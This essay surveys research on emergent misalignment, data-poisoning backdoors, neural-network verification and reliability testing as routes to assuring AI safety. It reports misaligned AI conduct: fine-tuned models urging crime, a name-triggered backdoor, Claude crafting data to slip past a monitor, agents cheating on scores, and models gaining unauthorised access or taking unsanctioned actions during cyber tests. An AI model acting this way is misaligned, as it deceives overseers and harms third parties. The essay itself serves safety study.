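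Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The original dataset has 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with vulnerable code. The researchers tested the models on 44 prompts, including a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

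They also found that the training data need not be code. They made sets of 6,000 questions on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Every set of wrong answers produced more misalignment than the insecure code. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers to the same questions had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than blatantly wrong advice, and it is harder to spot in a dataset.

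The change can be large. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, gave aligned answers more than 95 per cent of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, its chance of giving a misaligned answer was above 40 per cent. It gave the most misaligned answers to questions about safety and harm, but also gave some to questions about everyday relationships.

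*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in a further control in the original experiment, the effect did not appear when the insecure code came with an educational purpose. Insecure code cheats a user who receives it unawares, but not one who asked for it to teach a class. The model therefore seems to have learned something about the character of whoever gives such answers, as well as about code.

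*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task it is trained on, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. A group of experts who made predictions in advance failed to foresee that narrow training would have this broad effect. Quintin Pope, a researcher who is fairly optimistic about alignment, has argued that a learner rewarded for doing something will tend to do similar things later. That may well be true, but the experts' failure shows how poorly people can predict which things a network will treat as similar.

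Wang and colleagues did find a location of sorts for the fault. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" out of 2.1 million. When they compared the activity before and after fine-tuning, one feature stood out. They named it the "toxic persona" because it responds most strongly to the speech of morally dubious characters. When they artificially strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers, and when they weakened it in the misaligned models, much of the malice went away. This is more than Kane's essay would lead one to expect. But, as the researchers point out, they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and could easily provoke it, and neither would be true of an unknown fault.

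The misaligned model was surprisingly easy to repair. Fine-tuning it on just 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. The same amount of correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, lowered the score to 0.5 per cent, so good behaviour can spread too. However, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code, the original fault, than the one trained on secure code.

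### Why inspecting the data is not enough

If bad data causes bad behaviour, developers might inspect the data before using it. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested one such defence in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They had Claude write training data meant to pass a monitor and still misalign a small research model, and with enough attempts Claude succeeded.

Even an inspector who could judge every example perfectly would have a problem, because an example's effect depends on the rest of the dataset. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of its answers, none of which contained any German. A copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the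 model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. A hidden behaviour set off by a trigger like this is called a backdoor.

Harmless data can make the hidden lesson stronger. This seems odd, but people can learn in a similar way. Suppose somebody has drunk red wine only at one friend's house, and has had a headache each time. They will probably blame the wine. If they then drink the same wine elsewhere on twenty evenings without a headache, they will start to suspect the house. Without those harmless evenings, they would not have connected the headaches with the house. Clarke and colleagues suggest much the same explanation, using a simple statistical model. With only the first set of lists, training tends to associate German with the task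 of continuing lists. The ordinary lists rule that out, so training associates German with the name instead.

The effect also occurred with misbehaviour. The researchers used examples of a model cheating on tasks, each with an instruction that invited the cheating. A small model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers under that instruction 6.7 per cent of the time, about as often as before training. The rate rose to 15.7 per cent when they mixed in ordinary examples, but hardly changed under a normal instruction. The experiments used small models and purpose-built datasets, so it is unclear how often this happens by accident in commercial training. When two harmless components of a written program do harm together, a programmer can usually trace how data passes between them, whereas two training examples interact only through their effects on the same billions of parameters.

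### How networks tolerate damage

The argument that networks are easier to control than written programs starts from how easily a small mistake can break a program. Binary search, for example, should set *high* to the middle position minus one when the middle entry is too large. If somebody types a plus instead of the minus, the program can run forever. Each result inside a large network, by contrast, is typically a sum of thousands of terms, so an error in one term usually matters little.

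One detailed reply to Yudkowsky's essay "AGI Ruin" (2022), which lists reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, emphasizes this difference. The reply quotes a commenter, jdp, who thinks Yudkowsky wrongly treats networks as fragile, like a Boeing 747, where removing a few parts can be fatal. When researchers disable part of a network, jdp points out, later parts correct some of the errors without retraining. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent words can even produce a better model. Some models did behave bizarrely when given certain strange "words", such as SolidGoldMagikarp, but jdp attributes this to an ordinary software error: the words stayed in the vocabulary after the text containing them was dropped, so the models never learned what to do with them.

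Pope made a similar case in 2023, in a response to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Researchers can swap two neighbouring layers of a network and lose little performance. They can fine-tune two copies of a model on different tasks, add both sets of parameter changes to the original, and get a model that is good at both. They can double a model's size and it will usually still train well, whereas doubling a rocket's fuel tanks at random would make the rocket explode. Pope concludes that machine learning is unlike rocketry or computer security, and that people should be wary of applying intuitions from either.

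He describes networks as modular by default, but this is nearly the opposite of the modularity that Mozilla says makes Firefox possible to reason about. Firefox's programmers can state what each module does. In a network, researchers can swap neighbouring layers or remove one without much effect because the layers are redundant, but that redundancy also makes it hard to say what each layer contributes.

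Tolerance of random errors also gives little protection against errors that somebody has chosen. Suppose one unit of a network adds up *n* inputs, each multiplied by a parameter of size *w*, and every input changes by a small amount ε. If the changes go up or down at random, most of them cancel out, and the sum typically shifts by about *w*ε√*n*. If somebody chooses the directions so that every change pushes the sum the same way, it shifts by *w*ε*n*. With 10,000 inputs, the chosen changes have 100 times the effect of the random ones. A real network is more complicated than one sum, but this is part of the reason why a network that copes well with ordinary blur can still misclassify a deliberately altered picture that looks unchanged to a person.

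### Training away known failures

Better evidence for optimism comes from attempts to make models behave well. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to improve small models with about two to seven billion parameters. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and receive a score. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

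The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closes:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents' best method for deception closed about 82 per cent of the gap, averaged over several tests. Training that raised a model's honesty from 40 to 89 per cent of test cases, for example, would close that share. The average was a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve results on even a single test. Across the ten failures, the best results ranged from 26 per cent for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking, a form of specification gaming. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The winning methods also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

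The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours each. Their proposals covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on each. The agents had an advantage, because they tried about 150 methods for a typical failure while the people could not revise theirs. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap in about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples. The version that Anthropic released after full alignment training had closed 72 per cent.

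This is an advantage of learned systems. The agents could reduce deception without finding out which parameters caused it, while nobody can make Firefox safer by showing it 2,400 examples of good behaviour. But in the example above, the improved model is still dishonest in 11 per cent of cases, whereas a correct repair to binary search prevents the overflow every time. The method also needs a test for each failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents cannot fix a failure that is unknown or too rare to measure, and that some failures may appear only during tasks that last for days. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

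### The average and the worst case

Much of the disagreement arises because one side is talking about how a system usually behaves and the other about the worst thing it might do. Tolerance of random damage and training on good examples both improve average behaviour. Emergent misalignment is alarming, but it too is largely a failure of average behaviour, since it shows up on a few dozen ordinary questions and a small amount of good data nearly removes it. The difficulty of locating faults matters much more for the worst case than for the average. Developers can retrain a model without knowing where its faults are, but nobody can rule out a bad action without knowing which inputs could lead to it.

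For example, the model that Clarke and colleagues trained had a backdoor that made it answer in German about seven times out of ten when a prompt mentioned Michael. If one prompt in a thousand mentioned Michael, the model would answer in German about 0.07 per cent of the time, which a tester might easily miss, but anyone who knew the name could trigger the backdoor deliberately.

Pope argues that the worst case matters less in training than in computer security. A defence that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that still work. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters, doesn't look for ways to defeat the people using it. So in Pope's view, a technique that produces an AI with good values 99 per cent of the time is very close to a full solution.

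That figure is the share of training runs that turn out well, which is easy to confuse with the share of a system's decisions that are good. If a technique works in 99 of 100 runs, a company that uses it once has a 1 per cent chance of getting a bad system. If a system makes 99 per cent of its decisions well, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of making 1,000 decisions without a bad one is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The scores that Chen and colleagues report mostly measure the share of good decisions, so they offer little direct support for Pope's 99 per cent.

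Pope accepts that users will attack a model once it is public, and that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. He denies that good values require resistance to every possible input. Enough pain or exhaustion could make anyone act badly, and we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. He instead judges a system's values by whether it steers away from situations that would corrupt it. This is a good objection to demanding that an AI's values be perfect, though it leaves open whether an AI could reliably avoid such situations. It is a weaker objection to demanding perfect control of an AI's behaviour, which must also cover the situations the AI fails to avoid.

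Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, takes a position between the two sides. In an interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, he counts today's helpful chatbots as a success for alignment but thinks they are nowhere near reliable enough for the much higher stakes to come. In one of his examples, users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower figures to users who mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, its maker, but not to those who mentioned Google or OpenAI, a bias that no single conversation would reveal. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran simulations on models from six companies to try to provoke serious misconduct. Such simulations can show what a model is capable of doing, but not how often it would do so in normal use.

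Which measure matters more depends largely on who chooses the situations. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets the shop's agent to pay a refund it should refuse. Honest customers will rarely use that wording, and the shop may never notice the loss. But once a fraudster posts it online, it could become one of the most common requests the agent receives.

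## What can be proved about a neural network?

To rule out the wording that a fraudster might find, the shop would need a guarantee covering every request its network could receive, including those nobody has tried. Researchers do prove guarantees of roughly this kind, though about networks much simpler than a chatbot. The statement to prove usually has this form:

for every input *x* in a region *X*, the output *f*(*x*) lies in a safe set *S*.

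Here *f* is a trained network with fixed parameters. If *f* labels pictures, *X* might contain every picture that differs only slightly from one photo of a cat, and *S* every output in which "cat" gets the highest score. The proof is difficult because *X* contains far too many inputs to try one by one. Rice's theorem is not an obstacle, because *f* is one particular function and always halts.

### A network with two units

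Many networks consist of units that compute a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Take a network with two such units,

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1),

and suppose somebody wants to know its range for *x* from 0 to 2.

The quickest method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the smallest and largest possible values at each step. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 2. Since *x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The difference therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but loose, because the true range is 0 to 1. A difference of −1 would require the first unit to output 0, which happens only at *x* = 0, and the second to output 1, which happens only at *x* = 2. If all outputs up to 1.5 counted as safe, the network would be safe, but interval arithmetic would fail to prove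 it. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls such failures "stupid mistakes", but adds that methods of this kind work well in practice.

Splitting the region at *x* = 1 gives the exact answer, because the network is linear on each piece and the range of a linear function is easy to calculate. Between 0 and 1 the second unit outputs zero, so *f*(*x*) = *x*, which ranges from 0 to 1. Between 1 and 2 both units pass their input on, so *f*(*x*) = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1.

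Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so *n* units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, each with its own linear formula. A layer of *n* units can produce all 2ⁿ if each unit receives a different input. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Modern verifiers avoid most of these cases by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. In the example, the first unit's input is never negative, so ReLU(*x*) is *x*. The second unit may be on or off, but over this region ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between *x* − 1 and *x*/2. So *f*(*x*) is at least *x* − *x*/2, which is never negative, and at most *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. These bounds give the exact range, 0 to 1, without any split.

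In a larger network the lines usually give somewhat loose bounds. The verifier then picks a unit that might be on or off, treats the two cases separately and recalculates the bounds, which are now tighter. It drops every case where the bounds prove the property and splits the others again. This method, called branch and bound, may have to check exponentially many cases, but it often finishes after a few.

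### How far the method reaches

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues verified networks about ten times as large as earlier tools could handle. Their solver temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, repairs the inconsistencies as it goes, and considers a unit's active and inactive cases separately only when it has to. They tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 units and five inputs describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft. Some properties took days to check, and some checks never finished.

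Verification tools have competed every year since 2020 in a contest called VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, each with a time limit of under two minutes. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months by having Claude write the code.

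The table gives the winner's results on some of the problem sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice suits the situation, for whole ranges of positions and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Drone controller | 275 | The controller steers the drone back to a stable state | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Paraphrases of a sentence get the right label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
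| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Slight changes to a picture leave its label the same | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | As above | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 picture classifier | 138 million | As above | 18 | 0 | 0 |

How hard a proof is depends more on how many units could switch between on and off within the region than on the network's size. The winner proved every property of the largest network, VGG-16, but failed on over a third of the problems about transformers a thousandth of its size. The VGG-16 problems allow changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole picture, and if the changes are slight enough, most units never switch. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, are also harder because they multiply varying quantities together, and straight lines bound a product poorly.

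The score of 123 out of 200 on the transformer understates what the winner can do, because the developers of α,β-CROWN, who put this problem set together, left out the pictures that a simple method could handle. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. But the developers had also left out every picture for which they could find a counterexample, so this set can't show when a tool wrongly answers "proved", and ACT got ten answers wrong on other sets.

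Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then labels fewer pictures correctly. Kaulen trained networks this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. Their certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that they label correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label. When each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255, one network labelled 83.5 per cent of the pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent. For changes of up to 8 steps, which people barely notice, a network of the same design labelled 57.2 per cent correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5 per cent.

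"Proved" is also a weaker claim here than in Rocq or Lean, because the competition doesn't require tools to supply a proof that an independent program could check, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Anyone relying on a result must therefore trust the whole verifier, and verifiers have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample, and one of the winner's answers was marked wrong on a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Many tools also model the network with exact real numbers, although it runs on hardware that rounds.

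### Guarantees from noise and from understanding

Random smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. In a 2019 paper, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter turned any picture classifier into a new one that adds random noise to a picture many times, labels each noisy copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label appears with probability *p*, which must be over a half, they proved that no change to the picture smaller than

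*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.99 becomes about 2.33. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares, with brightness running from 0 to 1.

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the radius *R* is about 1.16, slightly more than the change that takes one colour value from black to full brightness. An input picture for VGG-16 has 150,528 such values, so a change within this radius, spread evenly over all of them, moves each by less than one step out of 255.

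The method works for networks of any size, and on ImageNet, a standard collection of large photos, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of test pictures at a radius of 0.5. Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so they estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, and each certificate had up to one chance in a thousand of being wrong. The guarantee covers only the new classifier, not the original network. Others have adapted the idea to text by deleting or swapping words at random, which certifies a sentence against a few changed words but not against a completely different wording of the same request.

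A third approach is to understand a network the way a programmer understands her own code. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues studied tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63 there are about 16.8 million inputs, so a computer can prove a network's accuracy by trying them all. The researchers looked for shorter proofs by working out how the network does the task, roughly by attending most to the largest number and copying it, and then proving bounds on how far the real parameters differ from that account. They tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful account gave a better bound on accuracy.

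The main difficulty was the parts of the network that the account left unexplained. Their effects on the output probably mostly cancel out, as random errors do. But without information about them, a proof has to allow for all of them pushing the output in the same direction, which may be enough to change the answer. In a deep network, the proof has to make this allowance at every layer.

Later in 2024 Chun Hei Yip and colleagues extended the approach to a layer of ReLU units in a network that does clock arithmetic and found that the layer approximates the area under a curve. Both networks are toy examples that solve problems with known answers. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, has instead pursued heuristic arguments, which treat leftover terms as unrelated until somebody shows otherwise. These arguments could handle noise much better, but they could miss a backdoor that somebody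 built by making those terms work together.

### How hard verification can get

The 2017 Reluplex paper also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, and a fast method for solving one such problem would give a fast method for solving them all. "Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists, but nobody has proved it.

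The NP-complete problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where the conditions look like "*a* or *b* or not *c*". A ReLU network can encode any such list, using 1 for true and 0 for false. For the example condition, it computes ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Each input *x* can be any number from 0 to 1, so the network also computes *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1), which is zero only when *x* is 0 or 1. It then adds up the results for the conditions and, separately, the results for the inputs. Some choice of inputs makes both totals zero exactly when the list can be satisfied, so a verifier that could quickly handle every ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

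The theorem doesn't establish how hard any particular network is to verify. VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems of up to 100 variables in much this way, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them.

Attention, the operation by which a transformer relates the words of a text to each other, is hard to verify in its own way. It multiplies a list of numbers for one word, the query, by a similar list, the key, for each word that might be relevant to it. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) shows that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem) even with two words, if the query and a key can both vary within boxes. If the query is fixed, finding the exact answer takes polynomial time for several common kinds of region. A verifier might therefore do well when only part of a text can change.

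The strongest result is about a simplified class of transformers in which each position reads from exactly one other position. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially with the transformer's size. The problem is this hard because a small transformer can check the steps of an enormous count. The shortest text it accepts can therefore have more than 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols, even though the transformer's size grows only like a power of *n*. For *n* = 10, that is a number with over 300 digits.

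No real model will ever read a text of that length. If the text is limited to a length that a computer can process, a counterexample is again quick to check, and the problem is no harder than the NP-complete ones. Bergsträßer and colleagues also suggest looking for types of transformer that can't encode such large counters. But they describe transformers as largely out of reach for today's verification tools, and the competition results mostly support this.

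### Does hardness make safety impossible?

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from such results. One theorem is that deciding whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. This is equivalent to the NP-completeness result, because a system is safe exactly when no counterexample exists. Yao infers that checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe, and that the computation required grows exponentially with capability.

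Yao extends the theorem to systems that may make a few errors, but only if the permitted error rate is lower than the system's smallest possible nonzero error rate. A system with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 2²⁰ possible input combinations, so if it errs at all, it errs on at least one in about a million. A lower permitted rate allows no errors, so the extension is still about perfect safety.

Another of Yao's theorems is that robustly safe settings of a network's parameters have zero volume among all possible settings, so training will almost never find one. The proof sketch relies on the claim that a tiny change of parameters can always make a safe network unsafe, which is true only of networks on the edge of being unsafe. The two-unit network above never outputs more than 1, so if the limit is 1.5, every network with nearly the same parameters is also safe, and these parameter settings fill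 a positive volume.

Engineers often ignore a bad worst case if it rarely comes up, but Yao argues that a capable AI with the wrong aims will search for the edge cases. This is a good reason to demand a guarantee covering the worst *input*. But the complexity theorems concern the worst *network*, the one that is hardest to verify, and an AI doesn't become harder to verify by looking for edge cases. The two worst cases would coincide if somebody built the network to resist inspection. Yao describes a system with a hidden trigger protected by cryptography, where finding the trigger is as hard as breaking the cryptography. A company that trains its own network can respond as the gatekeeper did with programs, by refusing any network it fails to verify, though this means also refusing some that are safe.

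*AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites the same theorems more cautiously. The theorems limit the prospect of one general procedure for certifying AI systems, but they don't show that every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness does not imply that the worst case takes exponential time. For that, computer scientists usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It says that for some ε above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with *n* variables in time proportional to 2 to the power ε*n*. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with an algorithm found by AI. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as 2 to the power of roughly

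*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*),

which for large enough *n* is less than 2 to the power ε*n*, however small ε is.

The theorems about verification would still hold if the exponential time hypothesis were false, because proofs of NP- and coNP-completeness compare problems with one another and assume nothing about how long 3-SAT takes. Bergsträßer and colleagues used a puzzle about arranging tiles, and their conclusion doesn't depend on whether P equals NP. Going from "NP-complete" to "exponential" does require a further assumption. Yao's proof of coNP-completeness doesn't use the hypothesis, but the claim that verification time grows exponentially needs it or a similar assumption.

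Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990 as a replacement. One form of it says that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2 to the power *n*¹⁻ᵋ for any fixed ε above zero, and the new algorithms are too slow to contradict it. The encoding of 3-SAT above needs only a few units per variable and condition, so if the hypothesis is true, no verifier could handle every network of *N* units in time 2 to the power *N*⁰·⁹⁹. For a million units, the exponent in that bound is about 871,000, compared with 1,000,000 for time 2 to the power *N*. Pessimists can therefore keep nearly the same claim about the worst case, but it now depends on a conjecture whose better-known relative has just turned out to be false.

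Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm changes nothing for anyone running a verifier today. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large a problem must be before the algorithm's proved running time beats that of the best older methods. Even after Majdoddin's improvements, and for an especially favourable kind of problem, it must have about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, a number with 127 digits.

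### From stable labels to honest agents

Most of the properties in the competition require that a small change to an input does not change its label. To control an agent, people would want to prove something like "it never deceives its user". One possible explanation for this gap is scale. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had over 1,200 times as many parameters as VGG-16, and an agent runs its model many times, using its earlier outputs as part of the input.

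Scale is the main problem when people can already write down the property they want to prove. The drone controller's designers, for example, had a mathematical description of how a drone moves and of what counts as stable, so their proofs cover behaviour over time and not just a label. They used a small network to approximate the drone's motion, so the proofs assume that this network is accurate. With better tools, the same approach might work for a larger controller and a more complicated machine.

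A faster verifier wouldn't help to rule out deception until somebody had specified *X* and *S*. A range for each pixel defines a set of similar pictures, but no such ranges define the situations in which an agent might deceive somebody. The words of an answer aren't enough to decide whether it belongs in *S*, because whether it is deceptive also depends on what is true, what the agent has represented as true and what the user will conclude. The familiar robustness property avoids these problems because it only requires a network to give similar pictures the same label, so even a network that labels every picture a cat satisfies it.

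The sentence classifier in the table shows the same problem in a network of only 4,000 parameters. Some of its verification problems concern whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, which a chatbot should answer honestly. The designers collected paraphrases of each question, used a separate language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing those lists. A proof covers every point in the box, but not a paraphrase outside it or mistakes by the language model that produced the numbers. α,β-CROWN found a wrongly classified point in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but such a point may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. The verifier settled all these verification problems, but it is still unclear how often the classifier would misunderstand a user.

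People could use a second network to define the safe set, by requiring a judge trained to recognise deception to approve every answer. The competition already has problems of this type. In one set, a network draws a road scene with a car at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. α,β-CROWN proved that the estimate stays close to the request in 8 of 21 cases and refuted it in 12. A proof covers only the second network's estimate, and a person might disagree about where the car is. With a judge of deception, the property would be exact and a verifier could in principle check it, but any lie that the judge failed to recognise would count as safe.

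## How much assurance can testing give?

Developers who can't prove that a network never deceives its users can still test it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The exception is a program with so few possible inputs that a computer can try them all. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) suggests that a modest 32-core machine could, within 24 hours, test every combination of inputs to software that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags, about 134 million (2²⁷) in all. A chatbot has far too many possible inputs for that, so testers have to try a sample and infer what they can from it.

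### The rule of three

Suppose the shop's refund agent fails on each request with probability *p*, and the test requests are independent random draws from the requests it will get in use. The chance that it passes *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

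*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the shop can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the agent fails on fewer than one request in 1,000. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing every test. To show with the same confidence that the agent makes fewer than one wrong refund in a million, the shop would need three million clean tests. Raising the confidence adds far fewer tests than lowering the failure rate this much, since 99 per cent confidence would take 4.6 million clean tests instead of three million. If one test failed, the shop would need about 4.7 million tests in total for 95 per cent confidence.

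The formula applies only if the company tests one version once. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes this kind of test as well established and considers systems that developers have already tuned to pass it. If a company tries 20 versions that each have a failure rate of exactly 3/*n*, each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. If a company keeps retraining until a version passes, that pass is much weaker evidence than the formula implies.

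### A billion hours without a failure

The formula also works for running time. After *T* hours without a failure, the 95 per cent bound is about 3/*T* failures per hour. A common requirement for critical systems on airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To demonstrate this, a test would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that even a system with a failure rate of one in a billion hours would have about a one-in-ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

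Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli took six experimental programs, extrapolated how much each repair reduced the failure rate, and estimated that finding the last bug keeping a program from the target would take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

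Repairs bring diminishing returns because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also calculate that, on their assumptions, somebody with no prior opinion who has seen *t*₀ hours without a failure should put the chance of getting through another *t* hours at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of one in the next ten hours is still about 1 per cent, and after a billion, the chance of getting through another billion is only 50 per cent.

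Both papers concluded that testing alone could not establish the reliability people wanted from critical software. It gives more assurance when engineers already have good reason to think that a program has no faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, split the chance that software survives *n* uses into two parts:

P(survives) = P(no faults) + P(faults) × (1 − *p*)ⁿ

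Here *p* is the failure rate if there are faults. The second part shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the first stays the same. If engineers can justify 90 per cent confidence that a program has no relevant faults, it has at least a 90 per cent chance of never failing. Testing then only has to show that the program would probably survive its early use even if it does have faults. A formal proof can justify that kind of confidence, but it is hard to see what could justify it for a chatbot, when verifiers find counterexamples even in networks with a few thousand parameters.

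AI companies have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can copy an agent cheaply. A million copies running at once would complete three billion hours of testing in about four months. For an agent, the number of tests may be less of an obstacle than the assumptions behind the formula.

### When tests differ from use

Independence is the easier assumption to check. Suppose the shop's 3,000 tests consist of 300 requests, each in ten wordings, and the agent gets all ten wordings of a request right or all ten wrong. The shop has in effect run only 300 tests, so the bound is 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

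Tests must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate from one setting to another. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from training and testing, for cases in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search found four, or about one in 120 million. All four came from cybersecurity tests built by a single partner, in which a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. In a different cybersecurity test, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's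 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two figures count somewhat different things, but they show that a failure rate averaged over millions of mostly harmless situations can be far lower than the rate in a dangerous one.

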